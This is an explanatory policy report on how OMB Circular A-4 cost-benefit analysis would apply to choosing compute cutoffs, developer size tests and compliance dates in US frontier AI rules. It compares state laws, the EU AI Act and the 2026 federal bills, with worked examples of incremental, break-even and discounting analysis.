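# Choosing compute thresholds, coverage and compliance dates for a US frontier AI rule under Circular A-4

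## What does Circular A-4 ask of an agency choosing among alternatives?

Circular A-4 is the White House's guidance to federal agencies on how to analyse the costs and benefits of a major regulation. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies on the president's behalf, issued it in 2003. An agency that follows it estimates the costs and benefits of both the rule it wants and other versions of that rule, called regulatory alternatives. It also explains why it did not choose those alternatives.

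Rules on the most capable AI models suit this exercise because most proposals involve the same few choices. Lawmakers choose how much computing power brings a model under the rule, whether smaller developers are exempt from the heavier duties, when the duties begin, and whether they fall on developers, cloud providers or chipmakers. No such federal statute was in force in early December 2026. The options for each choice come from pending bills, state and European law, and earlier federal proposals.

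Most US bills and state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model that a developer trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The number of operations that a law sets as its threshold is the compute cutoff. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. For ordinary text models, engineers estimate it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of words) that the model processes. A model with one trillion parameters that processes about 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations. On chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, that run would occupy some 29,000 chips for 100 days. California's frontier law also counts the developer's later fine-tuning and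 reinforcement learning, but not the computing used to answer users.

### The executive order and the circular's present status

The duty to compare alternatives predates the circular. Section 6(a)(3)(C) of Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires agencies to assess the costs and benefits of "potentially effective and reasonably feasible alternatives" to their largest rules, including alternatives the public proposes. The agency must then explain why it prefers its own plan. *OMB Circular No. A-4, "Regulatory Analysis"* (Bolten, 2003), the memorandum OMB's director sent to agencies with the circular, cites that section as the circular's basis. OMB had drafted the circular with the Council of Economic Advisers and put it through public comment and outside peer review.

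Agencies send their draft rules and analyses to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the branch of OMB that reviews them and can send them back. *Rulemaking* (2003), a study by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that this formal process had stayed essentially the same since 1993, though OIRA had recently put more weight on economic analysis.

The full Circular A-4 analysis applies to "economically significant" rules. Graham, in *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis*, wrote as OIRA's administrator in 2004 that these are generally rules with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. The Biden administration doubled the threshold to $200 million in 2023. JD Supra's *OFCCP Week in Review* (2023) noted that most proposed rules from the Labor Department office that polices discrimination by federal contractors would fall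 below the new threshold and get only a cursory review. The threshold has since returned to $100 million, the figure used in OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a list dated 21 May. The same definition also covers a rule that would materially harm a sector of the economy, productivity, competition or jobs, whatever its dollar effect.

A frontier AI rule could require analysis even if it bound only a handful of companies and its paperwork alone cost well under $100 million a year. An "effect on the economy" includes benefits as well as costs, so an agency that claims its rule will prevent a very expensive accident can hardly also claim that the rule is too small to analyse. A low cutoff that slowed a whole sector could also meet the definition by harming productivity or competition.

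Which agency writes the rule also matters less than it once did. Historically independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission were long outside OIRA's review. Under OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025), they must now comply with the review requirements of Executive Order 12866.

OMB replaced the 2003 circular once, with a 93-page revision published on 9 November 2023. The archived White House *Regulatory Matters* page lists the older text as superseded and rescinded. Several of the revision's changes affect the results of an analysis. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the final version set a default discount rate of 2.0% and kept the draft's recommendations that agencies may weight gains by who receives them and should count effects on the whole world. The revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and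 to other final rules only from 1 January 2025.

The 2023 circular hardly had time to affect the final rules. On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, published in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025). Section 6(b) orders OMB's director to revoke the 2023 circular with all its appendices and to reinstate the version of 17 September 2003. The order does not itself revoke the circular, but it leaves the director no choice. The wider cost-benefit requirement plainly still applies. Leiserson, in *Reforming regulation*, a Hamilton Project proposal of October 2026, describes it as a present burden that he would like to lift from tax and benefit rules. An agency working on a frontier AI rule in late 2026 should therefore start from the 2003 text, but remember that it is guidance, which OMB can change without Congress. Cordes,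 one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, still favours a revision, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026).

Executive Order 14192 also requires an agency that issues a new regulation to identify ten existing ones for elimination. This ten-for-one rule is in tension with Circular A-4, which directs an agency towards the option with the largest net benefits, even if it is expensive. The ten-for-one system has its own accounting of regulatory costs, which favors lower-cost options.

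### The list of alternatives and the three-option advice

In the 2003 text, OMB accepts that no agency can study every alternative, so it lets the agency discard some after a preliminary look. It calls the number to study in detail a matter of judgment. It then lists nine kinds of alternative that an agency should consider, most of which have an obvious counterpart in a rule on frontier models.

| Kind of alternative in the 2003 circular | Counterpart in a frontier AI rule |
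|---|---|
| Choices defined by statute | Whatever range Congress leaves open, such as a power to adjust the cutoff |
| Compliance dates | The day on which developers must first report or publish |
| Enforcement methods | Inspections, periodic reports, penalties |
| Degrees of stringency | A lower or higher compute cutoff; heavier or lighter duties |
| Requirements by size of firm | A revenue or spending condition for the heavier duties |
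| Requirements by region | Few uses, since developers offer the same model nationwide |
| Performance standards instead of design standards | A required level of protection instead of a prescribed safeguard |
| Market-oriented approaches instead of direct controls | Fees, liability or compulsory insurance |
| Informational measures instead of regulation | Publication of safety plans and test results |

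The list has no heading for the point of obligation, meaning the party in the supply chain that carries the legal duty. An agency still has to consider that question, because OMB introduces the list with a broader instruction to explore changes to some or all of a rule's attributes, and who is regulated is a basic attribute of any rule.

Where there is a "continuum" of possible standards, Circular A-4 says an agency "generally should analyze at least three options": the one it prefers, a more stringent one that brings additional benefits and presumably costs more, and a less stringent one that costs less and presumably brings fewer benefits. Because of the word "generally", an agency whose preferred standard is already at the limit of technical feasibility need not invent a stricter one. OMB also wants the options to be reasonable and deserve careful consideration, which rules out alternatives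 included only to make the preferred option look better.

Compute cutoffs fit this advice unusually well because training compute is a number, and a legislator can set the cutoff at 10^25, 10^26, 10^27 or anywhere between. Compliance dates also form a continuum.

An agency considering three cutoffs, three size tests, three dates and three points of obligation has 81 possible rules to compare. OMB asks agencies to analyse distinct provisions separately, by estimating the rule's net benefits with and without each one, but acknowledges that testing every combination is impractical when there are many provisions and they affect one another. The agency then picks the most important combinations for the main analysis and records everything else it considered in a list or table.

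### When a statute has already narrowed the choice

The statute behind a frontier AI rule would probably fix some of these settings. Congress might set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations and leave only the dates and the reporting forms to the agency. OMB gives instructions for this situation in three places in the circular.

If a statute sets a specific requirement and the agency is considering going further, it should study reasonable alternatives across the full range of its legal discretion, including the statutory minimum. If the law rules out the option that would best satisfy Executive Order 12866, the agency should identify the constraint and estimate its opportunity cost, which is the net benefit the country gives up because of it. For example, if the law fixes a standard worth $20 million a year in net benefits and forbids one worth $50 million, the constraint costs $30 million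 a year. The agency still cannot choose the better standard, but Congress can use the estimate to decide whether to amend the law. Analyzing alternative compute thresholds is therefore worthwhile even when the statute names one.

The remaining instruction is about the starting point for measuring a rule's costs and benefits. Hay and Xie (2023) compare the 2003 text with the draft revision on this point. Under the 2003 text, when large parts of a rule merely restate statutory requirements that would take effect anyway, the agency should measure from the world before the statute. If it can separate out the parts where it has discretion, it may measure those from the world after the statute. For example, a law might require handrails of at least 30 inches, costing builders $10 million a year, and an agency might require 36 inches, costing $2 million more. The rule then costs $12 million a year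 from the pre-statute starting point and $2 million from the post-statute one. Both figures are correct, but the second counts only what the agency added. Hay and Xie found the revision more favourable to the post-statute figure, so the return to the 2003 text makes it harder for an agency to leave out Congress's share of the cost.

### Measuring from a baseline

The starting point is the baseline, which OMB defines as "the best assessment of the way the world would look absent the proposed action". That world often differs from today's. Suppose table saws injure 1,000 people this year, but safer saws are already replacing old ones, so injuries would fall to 700 in five years without a rule. A rule that lowers them to 500 in that year prevents 200 injuries. An agency that compared the 500 with today's 1,000 would claim that the rule prevents 500, two and a half times the actual benefit.

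The draft revision, as quoted by Hay and Xie, says that when harms are likely to grow more severe over time, the baseline should show that growth. The 2003 text has no such sentence, but it tells agencies to consider how the market will evolve, what other governments will require and how fully firms will comply. For frontier AI, more capable models may raise the harm that a rule could prevent, while state laws that already bind the same developers reduce what a federal rule adds. Where more than one baseline is reasonable and the choice changes the results, OMB asks for results under each.

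### How a good total can hide a bad last step

Incremental analysis compares each option with the next less strict one. OMB asks for it alongside the totals, and states that comparing the preferred option with the baseline alone is not adequate. The following example shows why, using three possible limits on a contaminant in drinking water and invented amounts in millions of dollars a year.

| Limit | Total cost | Total benefit | Total net benefit | Cost of this step | Benefit of this step | Net benefit of this step |
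|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 10 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 40 | +30 |
| Middle | 25 | 70 | 45 | 15 | 30 | +15 |
| Strict | 60 | 85 | 25 | 35 | 15 | −20 |

An agency that favoured the strict limit could truthfully report benefits of $85 million against costs of $60 million, leaving the country $25 million a year better off than with no rule. Those totals would not show that moving from the middle limit to the strict one adds $15 million in benefits and $35 million in costs, and that the country would therefore be $20 million a year better off with the middle limit.

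Choosing the alternative with the highest ratio of benefits to costs would err in the other direction, by favoring the loose limit. That limit yields $4 in benefits per dollar of cost, compared with $2.80 for the middle limit, but the middle limit's net benefits are $15 million higher. For this reason, OMB warns agencies not to use the ratio as an indicator of net benefits.

A weakness of the method is that the result depends on which neighbouring options the agency picks. Suppose the agency replaces the loose and middle limits with a feeble one that costs $5 million and brings $8 million in benefits. The step up to the strict limit now costs $55 million and brings $77 million, an apparent gain of $22 million, even though the strict limit itself has not changed. Three options satisfy the letter of OMB's advice, but they reveal a last step whose costs exceed its benefits only if they are close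 enough together. Because compute thresholds are usually written as powers of ten, an agency may be tempted to space its options by factors of ten, but a great many models can fall between one power of ten and the next.

### Benefits that nobody can price, and benefits that come later

All of this assumes that the agency can put a value on the benefits. When it can't do so for important ones, OMB asks for a break-even analysis, also called a threshold analysis. The agency works out how large the unvalued benefits would have to be for the rule's total benefits to equal its costs. For example, a dam inspection programme might cost $50 million a year, and a dam failure might do $2 billion of damage. The inspections would break even if they lowered the annual chance of a failure by 2.5 percentage points, since 2.5% of $2 billion is $50 million. If the chance without inspections is 5%, they would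 have to halve it. If it is only 1%, even preventing every failure would not cover the cost, because removing the whole risk is worth just $20 million a year.

The result is a threshold the rule has to meet. The calculation gives no evidence of whether the rule meets it, so someone still has to judge that. But it does keep an agency from treating an effect as zero because no one has put a dollar value on it, which is a common error. Leiserson describes a case in which the analysis left out a policy's main purpose. In 2024 the Treasury announced measures against a tax-avoidance strategy among large partnerships, and expected them to raise more than $100 billion over a decade. When the next administration moved to reverse one part, its analysis reported only one economic effect, a saving of $163 million in compliance costs, because formal cost-benefit analysis treats tax payments as transfers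 that cancel out. His case for an exemption does not extend to a rule against AI accidents, because such a rule is not a transfer. But an agency that counted the compliance costs and left out the accidents would produce an equally lopsided analysis.

A dollar of benefit ten years from now is worth less than a dollar today, and the discount rate sets how much less. Under the 2003 text, agencies should report net benefits at two rates, 3% and 7% a year after inflation. The 7% rate is OMB's estimate of the average pre-tax return on private capital, and it suits rules that mainly displace investment. The 3% rate represents the rate at which people discount future consumption, which OMB approximated with the real return on long-term government debt.

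A flood wall costs $60 million today and prevents $100 million of damage in ten years. At a 3% discount rate, that future benefit is worth $74 million now (100 divided by 1.03 to the tenth power), so the wall has a net benefit of $14 million. At 7%, the benefit is worth $51 million, and the wall has a net loss of $9 million. Under the 2.0% default of the 2023 revision, the net benefit would have been $22 million. The rate matters much less for nearer events: $100 million of damage two years away is worth $94 million at 3% and $87 million at 7%. If the harms that a frontier AI rule might prevent are only a few years off, the choice of rate will matter much less than the guess about how likely they are.

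### Whether agencies take the comparison seriously

An agency can easily follow these instructions on paper after it has made its real decision. In a 2017 article, *What's Wrong with the Back of the Envelope?*, the regulation scholars Christopher Carrigan and Stuart Shapiro argued that agencies tend to produce elaborate analyses too late, when the policy is all but settled, and mostly use the numbers to defend it. They proposed making rough calculations for several options much earlier. The article is more an argument about timing and incentives than a measurement. *Developing Regulatory Alternatives Through Early Input*, their 2021 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, covers how agencies can collect alternatives from outside before they publish a proposed rule, while it is still easy to change course.

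The available measurement of how agencies compare alternatives dates from 2000, when Robert Hahn and colleagues reviewed the economic analyses of 48 major health, safety and environmental rules from the second half of the 1990s. Agencies discussed no alternatives in 27% of the analyses and quantified both the costs and the benefits of alternatives in only 31%. The rules predate Circular A-4, so the results don't measure how well agencies have followed it, but they show that Executive Order 12866, which already required agencies to compare alternatives, was not enough to ensure that they did.

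A frontier AI rule would be especially prone to this problem. The 10^26 threshold already appears in state laws and in bills before Congress, so an agency could easily adopt it at the outset and add two nearby alternatives only at the end. For the comparison to inform its choice, the agency has to estimate the costs of several cutoffs and the harm each would prevent before it announces a preferred one.

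## Which thresholds, exemptions and dates are on the table?

An agency writing a frontier AI rule can draw its alternatives from nine laws, orders and bills. Most of them use a compute cutoff to decide which models are covered and a size test, based on revenue or spending, to decide which developers have the heavier duties. The cutoff is 10^26 operations in most of the American texts and 10^25 in European law. The size tests vary far more, from $50 million to $5 billion in revenue.

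### The laws and orders that came first

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set the first federal compute cutoffs. It required developers to report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the models learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. The order had no company-size test, and it let Commerce raise or lower the cutoffs. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, and it now matters mainly because it brought the 10^26 figure into federal policy.

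The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. About 2,900 of the chips in the previous section's example would reach that figure in 100 days, a tenth of the number needed for 10^26. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the cutoff. The Commission can also raise or lower the cutoff. The Act's duties for such models have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market at that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

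California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the definitions Counsel Stack reproduces, a frontier developer is an entity that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, while other frontier developers must produce a shorter report on each model they release.

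New York uses the same two numbers. The amendment to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research, and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It also moves the start of the duties from 90 days after the original act became law to 1 January 2027.

Illinois's SB 315 adds a third-party audit to the transparency requirements of California and New York, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, written the week the Illinois House passed the bill in May 2026. The audit checks whether companies follow their own safety policies. The bill applies only to the very largest developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Governor JB Pritzker had confirmed that he would sign it.

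The state laws in California and New York apply only to developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts them with California's failed SB 1047, which would also have placed obligations on compute providers and auditors.

### The federal proposals of 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (US House of Representatives, 2026). According to the Institute for Law & AI, they published it to get reactions and had not yet introduced it. The draft keeps the 10^26 cutoff but, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, adds a revenue condition to the definition of a frontier developer. A company with revenue of $50 million or less in the previous year would therefore be exempt, whatever it had trained. A developer with revenue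 above $500 million would have one year from enactment to publish a safety framework and hire a licensed outside verifier.

The draft's transparency section would also expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. Since large developers would have the first year to prepare, the framework would be compulsory for only two years. An agency analysing a rule under that draft could count costs or benefits over only a very short period.

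Obernolte and Trahan replaced the draft in July with the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which is now the most detailed federal option. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from the same month, focuses more on emergencies. According to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), the bill would require AI companies to report incidents to the government and set up a formal response procedure, with steps from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown. Lieu complained that the Commerce Department had to use an export law to temporarily hold back Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

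Anthropic began circulating a draft bill, the AEGIS Act, among congressional offices in the autumn. The bill is based on the company's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June. Quartz (2026) described the framework as applying to models above 10^25 operations. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, gives the framework's size test as annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion.

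There may also be a Senate bill. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reported in October that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had drafted one on catastrophic AI risks. That single report gives no cutoff, size test or date, so the bill can't yet be compared with the other options.

In the table below, a dash means that the accounts named above give no figure.

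| Law or proposal | Compute cutoff | Size test | Who is bound | First compliance date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological-sequence models | None | Developers; owners of very large computing clusters | Late January 2024 | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for older models | In force |
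| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Over $500M revenue in the preceding year, for heavier duties | Developers | 1 January 2026 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Over $500M revenue in the preceding year, for heavier duties | Developers, with a university exemption | 1 January 2027 | Enacted, not yet in effect |
| Illinois SB 315 | — | Only the very largest developers; amount — | Developers | — | Passed May 2026; governor promised to sign |
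| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | Over $50M annual revenue for any duty; over $500M for heavier duties | Developers | One year after enactment for the framework | Discussion draft, since superseded |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | None for basic duties; revenue and spending tests for two higher tiers | Developers | One year after enactment for the framework, or later for new entrants | Introduced July 2026 |
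| AI Kill Switch Act | — | — | AI companies | — | House bill, July 2026 |
| AEGIS Act | 10^25, as reported | In the June framework: over $500M AI revenue or over $1B AI research a year | Developers | — | Private draft |

### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers every developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. The bill then groups these developers by their financial totals over the preceding 36 months, including those of affiliates.

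A developer that meets only the compute cutoff is in the base tier. It must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially changed model, and must report a critical safety incident to the government within 72 hours of learning the relevant facts. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue emergency orders suspending the developer's work on a model, or the model's release or internal use, if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

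A *large* frontier developer is one that had more than $50 million in revenue over the 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and send it regular summaries of the risks from internal use of its models. An independent auditor checks once a year whether the developer has followed its framework.

A *very large* frontier developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. It must also retain a licensed independent verification organisation, which assesses both whether the company follows its framework and safeguards and whether they are good enough. The test for the latter resembles a small cost-benefit analysis, in which the model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk.

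The June draft would have required a company to use an outside verifier once its annual revenue passed $500 million. The July bill requires this only of much bigger companies, but its base tier covers more developers because that tier no longer has a revenue floor.

Two hypothetical companies, each with a model above 10^26 operations, show how differently the texts treat the same firm. The first is a research lab with $20 million a year in revenue and $500 million a year in AI spending. Over 36 months, its revenue is $60 million and its AI spending is $1.5 billion, so it is a large developer under the FRONTIER Act. In California it would have only the basic duties, and under the June draft it would have none. The second company has $600 million a year in revenue and spends $250 million a year on AI. It would be a large developer in California and under the June draft, but it would be in the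 FRONTIER Act's base tier because its AI spending over three years is only $750 million.

Because each higher tier requires both revenue and spending, a lab that spent $30 billion but took in only $4 billion over the 36 months would not be very large. California's definition of an affiliate covers direct or indirect control, but the federal bill mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, the bill could leave out the revenue and spending of a parent company that owns the developer directly.

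The bill staggers its dates by tier. The report on new models has no stated grace period. Large developers must publish a framework and arrange their first audit within one year of enactment or within 90 days of first qualifying as large, whichever is later. The Commerce Department has 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so if it met its deadline, developers would have about six months to adapt. The verification duty begins one year after the Department first licenses a verifier with room for a client, or 90 days after the developer qualifies as very large, whichever is later, so it would never begin if the Department licensed nobody.

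### Section 3(f): thresholds that can only rise

Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act lets a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, change who is covered by raising any of five numbers through regulation. These are the compute cutoff and the revenue and spending amounts for each of the two higher tiers. Section 3(f) does not let the Under Secretary lower them.

Under the introduced text, moving a threshold can only release developers from duties, though some critics have feared the opposite. *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi's July 2026 AI newsletter, describes an early analysis that called the bill awful because the regulator "could move the thresholds" and so burden openly released models. The Under Secretary could still make the duties heavier without moving a threshold, for example by setting demanding minimum requirements for frameworks or by deciding that minor changes to a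 model count as substantial.

The criteria for using the power, unlike the power itself, run in both directions. The Under Secretary must choose the level "best calculated" to include the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and to leave out those whose activities do not. In doing so, the official takes account of:

- advances in algorithms and hardware
- changes in the cost of developing and training models
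- inflation
- the expected effect on the companies concerned

Inflation is a reason to raise the dollar amounts. Cheaper hardware might be a reason to raise the compute cutoff, if it let many more developers afford to cross it with models that posed little danger. Better algorithms are usually a reason to lower the cutoff, because they let a developer build an equally capable model with less computing, so a dangerous model could fall below 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary would have to consider that possibility but could not act on it under section 3(f).

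At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the decision and its basis. An increase takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication of the final rule and applies only to obligations that arise from then on.

It is less clear whether the Under Secretary could lower the threshold after raising it too far. Suppose one rule raised it to 10^27 operations and a later official wanted 3 × 10^26. That would be a decrease from the current rule but still an increase over the number in the statute. Because the bill allows increases to the threshold "specified" in the statute, a court could read it as either permitting or barring the change. Congress would also need to fix an error in the introduced text, where section 3(f) refers to lettered subsections of section 2, which contains only numbered paragraphs.

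The June draft left all such changes to Congress. Each year from January 2028, a federal official would have recommended new definitions after considering, among other things, how easily a company could tell whether the law applied to it.

### How Circular A-4 would apply to an increase

An increase under section 3(f) would require public notice and comment, and a full Circular A-4 analysis if its annual effect reached $100 million. The compliance savings for the few developers no longer covered might not reach that amount, but the cost of the lost protection could. The bill defines catastrophic risk as involving more than $1 billion in property damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. If an increase raised the annual chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point, its expected cost would be $100 million a year.

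If the Under Secretary favoured 10^27 operations, the baseline would be the statute's 10^26. Because raising the threshold loosens the rule, the analysis would count the compliance costs saved by each increase as its benefit and the protection lost as its cost. OMB's advice to study three options would be easy to follow, because the Under Secretary could lawfully choose 3 × 10^26 as a stricter alternative and 3 × 10^27 as a looser one. Comparing each option with the next lower threshold would show whether the first small increase produced most of the savings and the later ones most of the added danger.

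That comparison could conflict with the statute's criterion, which concerns sorting models correctly and does not specify how to weigh one kind of error against the other. If raising the threshold to 3 × 10^26 released ten models from the rule, nine harmless and one dangerous, a count of errors would favour the increase, because it would correct nine errors and make one. But suppose each release saved $2 million a year, or $20 million in all, and the dangerous model had a 1% yearly chance of causing a $5 billion accident, which the rule would have halved. The lost protection would be worth $25 million a year, so the increase would leave the country $5 million a year worse off, a loss that an Under Secretary who only counted errors would miss.

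Changing the compute cutoff also has wider consequences than changing the dollar amounts. If the Under Secretary raised the $10 billion spending test, some very large developers would be reclassified as large developers and would keep most of their duties. Raising the compute cutoff would remove models that fell below it from the bill entirely, including from its incident reporting and emergency orders. State law might not cover those models. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the same areas, and its sponsors aimed that clause at the California, New York and Illinois laws. An analysis that assumed those laws would still protect the public from these models could therefore understate the cost of raising the cutoff.

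Whatever the analysis showed, Section 3(f) would bar the Under Secretary from adopting a cutoff of 10^25 or 3 × 10^25, lower revenue or spending amounts, or a tier that a developer could enter by revenue or spending alone. The Under Secretary also could not replace training compute with a test of what models can do, postpone the one-year deadline for frameworks, or transfer the developers' duties to cloud providers or chipmakers. The agency should still estimate the opportunity cost of these limits, as the 2003 circular calls for. If Commerce analyzed only cutoffs of 10^26 and above, Congress would lack the figures it would need to decide whether the one-way power was a mistake.

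The bill makes it fairly easy to avoid this work. If the Under Secretary decides to keep the current thresholds, he or she only has to publish that decision and its basis. This involves no new regulation, so it probably requires no Circular A-4 analysis. The full comparison would happen only when the Under Secretary wanted to loosen the rule, which the ten-for-one order also favors.

### The dispute over 10^25 operations

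The AEGIS draft became public on 16 October 2026, when Politico reported on it and Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating the text. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which summarises Politico's account, developers would test their models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if there was an imminent disaster that would kill or badly hurt over 50 people or cause losses above $1 billion.

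David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, objected the next day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the opening of his post on X, in which he asks whether 10^25 operations is still the frontier. He allows that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but warns that the draft as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A month earlier, in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that they had a duopoly at the frontier and should stop pretending that they needed evaluators "to police competitors who aren't even at the frontier".

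Sacks wrote "eventually" in his October post, which matters because a fixed cutoff covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. The 10^25 cutoff is also a tenth of the figure in the state laws. But a compute cutoff determines coverage on its own only if there is no size test. If the draft keeps the one in Anthropic's June framework, a startup that crossed 10^25 operations would still be exempt until it had more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Most Silicon Valley companies are nowhere near either amount. Baker Botts attributes that test to the framework and does not confirm that it is in the bill, so Sacks's prediction is hard to judge without the draft's definitions. It would be much more plausible if Anthropic had dropped the size test between the framework and the bill.

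Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered critics in a post that Zvi reprinted. He named four main criticisms, none of them about the compute cutoff: the draft's override of state laws, the burden of proof for blocking a model, the "risk thresholds", and whether the company had learned enough from the summer's incidents. The risk thresholds he meant are the $1 billion and 50-person tests for harm, which he said came from California law and might need another look. Anthropic came closest to answering Sacks on startups in October 2025, during an earlier quarrel with him over SB 53. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued then that simple rules with thresholds protecting startups could benefit "the entire ecosystem".

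Other critics consider the draft too weak. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Zvi reached the same verdict more harshly. They and Sacks could both be right, because a bill can cover more models and still require less of their developers. The AEGIS draft has the lower reported cutoff, but Commerce would need a judge to halt a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary issue the order and leaves the developer to challenge it afterwards. An agency following Circular A-4 would therefore have to compare the cutoffs with the duties held constant, and then the duties with the cutoff held constant, rather than simply label one bill stricter.

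## How well does training compute identify dangerous models?

The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 operations matters only if training compute helps a regulator identify dangerous models, which it does indirectly. Any cutoff will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. A lower cutoff covers more harmless models but misses fewer dangerous ones.

The cost of each error depends on what the rule requires for models above the cutoff. Suppose developers release 40 models in a year, of which four are dangerous. A cutoff of 10^26 covers ten models, including three of the dangerous ones, and a cutoff of 10^25 covers 25, including all four. The lower cutoff therefore covers one more dangerous model and 14 more harmless ones. If the rule requires a safety test that costs $1 million per model, covering the fourth dangerous model costs an extra $15 million. If the rule keeps covered models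 off the market, at a loss of $200 million each, the extra cost is $3 billion.

### Counting the operations

The usual estimate of training compute is six operations times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. To process each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. It then does about four more per parameter to work backwards through the model and find out how each parameter should change.

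Consider a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

The word "active" is needed because many large models use only some of their parameters to process each token. This model's main training run, called pre-training, falls just under a cutoff of 10^26. Suppose its developer then uses another 10% of that compute on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards its successes. The total rises to about 1.06 × 10^26, which is above the cutoff. Any later training above about 4% of the pre-training compute would also push the total past it. California's law and the FRONTIER Act would cover this developer because both count later training, but a rule that counted only pre-training would not.

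*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommended counting only pre-training compute. It argued that research linking compute to performance had measured only pre-training, that later training usually added about 1%, and that developers fine-tune models too often to remeasure compute each time. The 1% figure is now outdated. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reported that by summer 2025 industry observers put later training at 10% to 20% of the total and expected the share to grow.

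Counting all the computing raises questions about what to include. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes the computing that produces synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count work twice when a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy. If the example model lost a week of a 100-day run this way, counting the repeated work would push it over the cutoff. They also ask what "training" would mean for a model that keeps learning after release. A regulator can answer these questions, but states may answer them differently, and a company just under the cutoff has a reason to prefer the answers that count the least computing.

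Heim and Koessler were less worried about precision, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. A developer that avoids the threshold on a technicality with one model will probably exceed it by a wide margin with the next.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler concede that training compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, which is its error in predicting data. A model with lower loss tends to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm. Each of these relationships is imprecise. Abilities can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly, and the harm a capable model does depends on who wants to misuse it and how well others can defend themselves.

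Their case for using compute anyway is mostly practical. A developer has to plan a large run, so it knows roughly how many operations the run will take before it begins. A rule can therefore require protection against theft during training, before there is a finished model to test. An outsider can also check the figure from the hardware. A single Nvidia A100 chip performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a week. A cloud provider that knows how many chips a customer used, and for how long, can calculate an upper limit on the total without seeing the model or its data.

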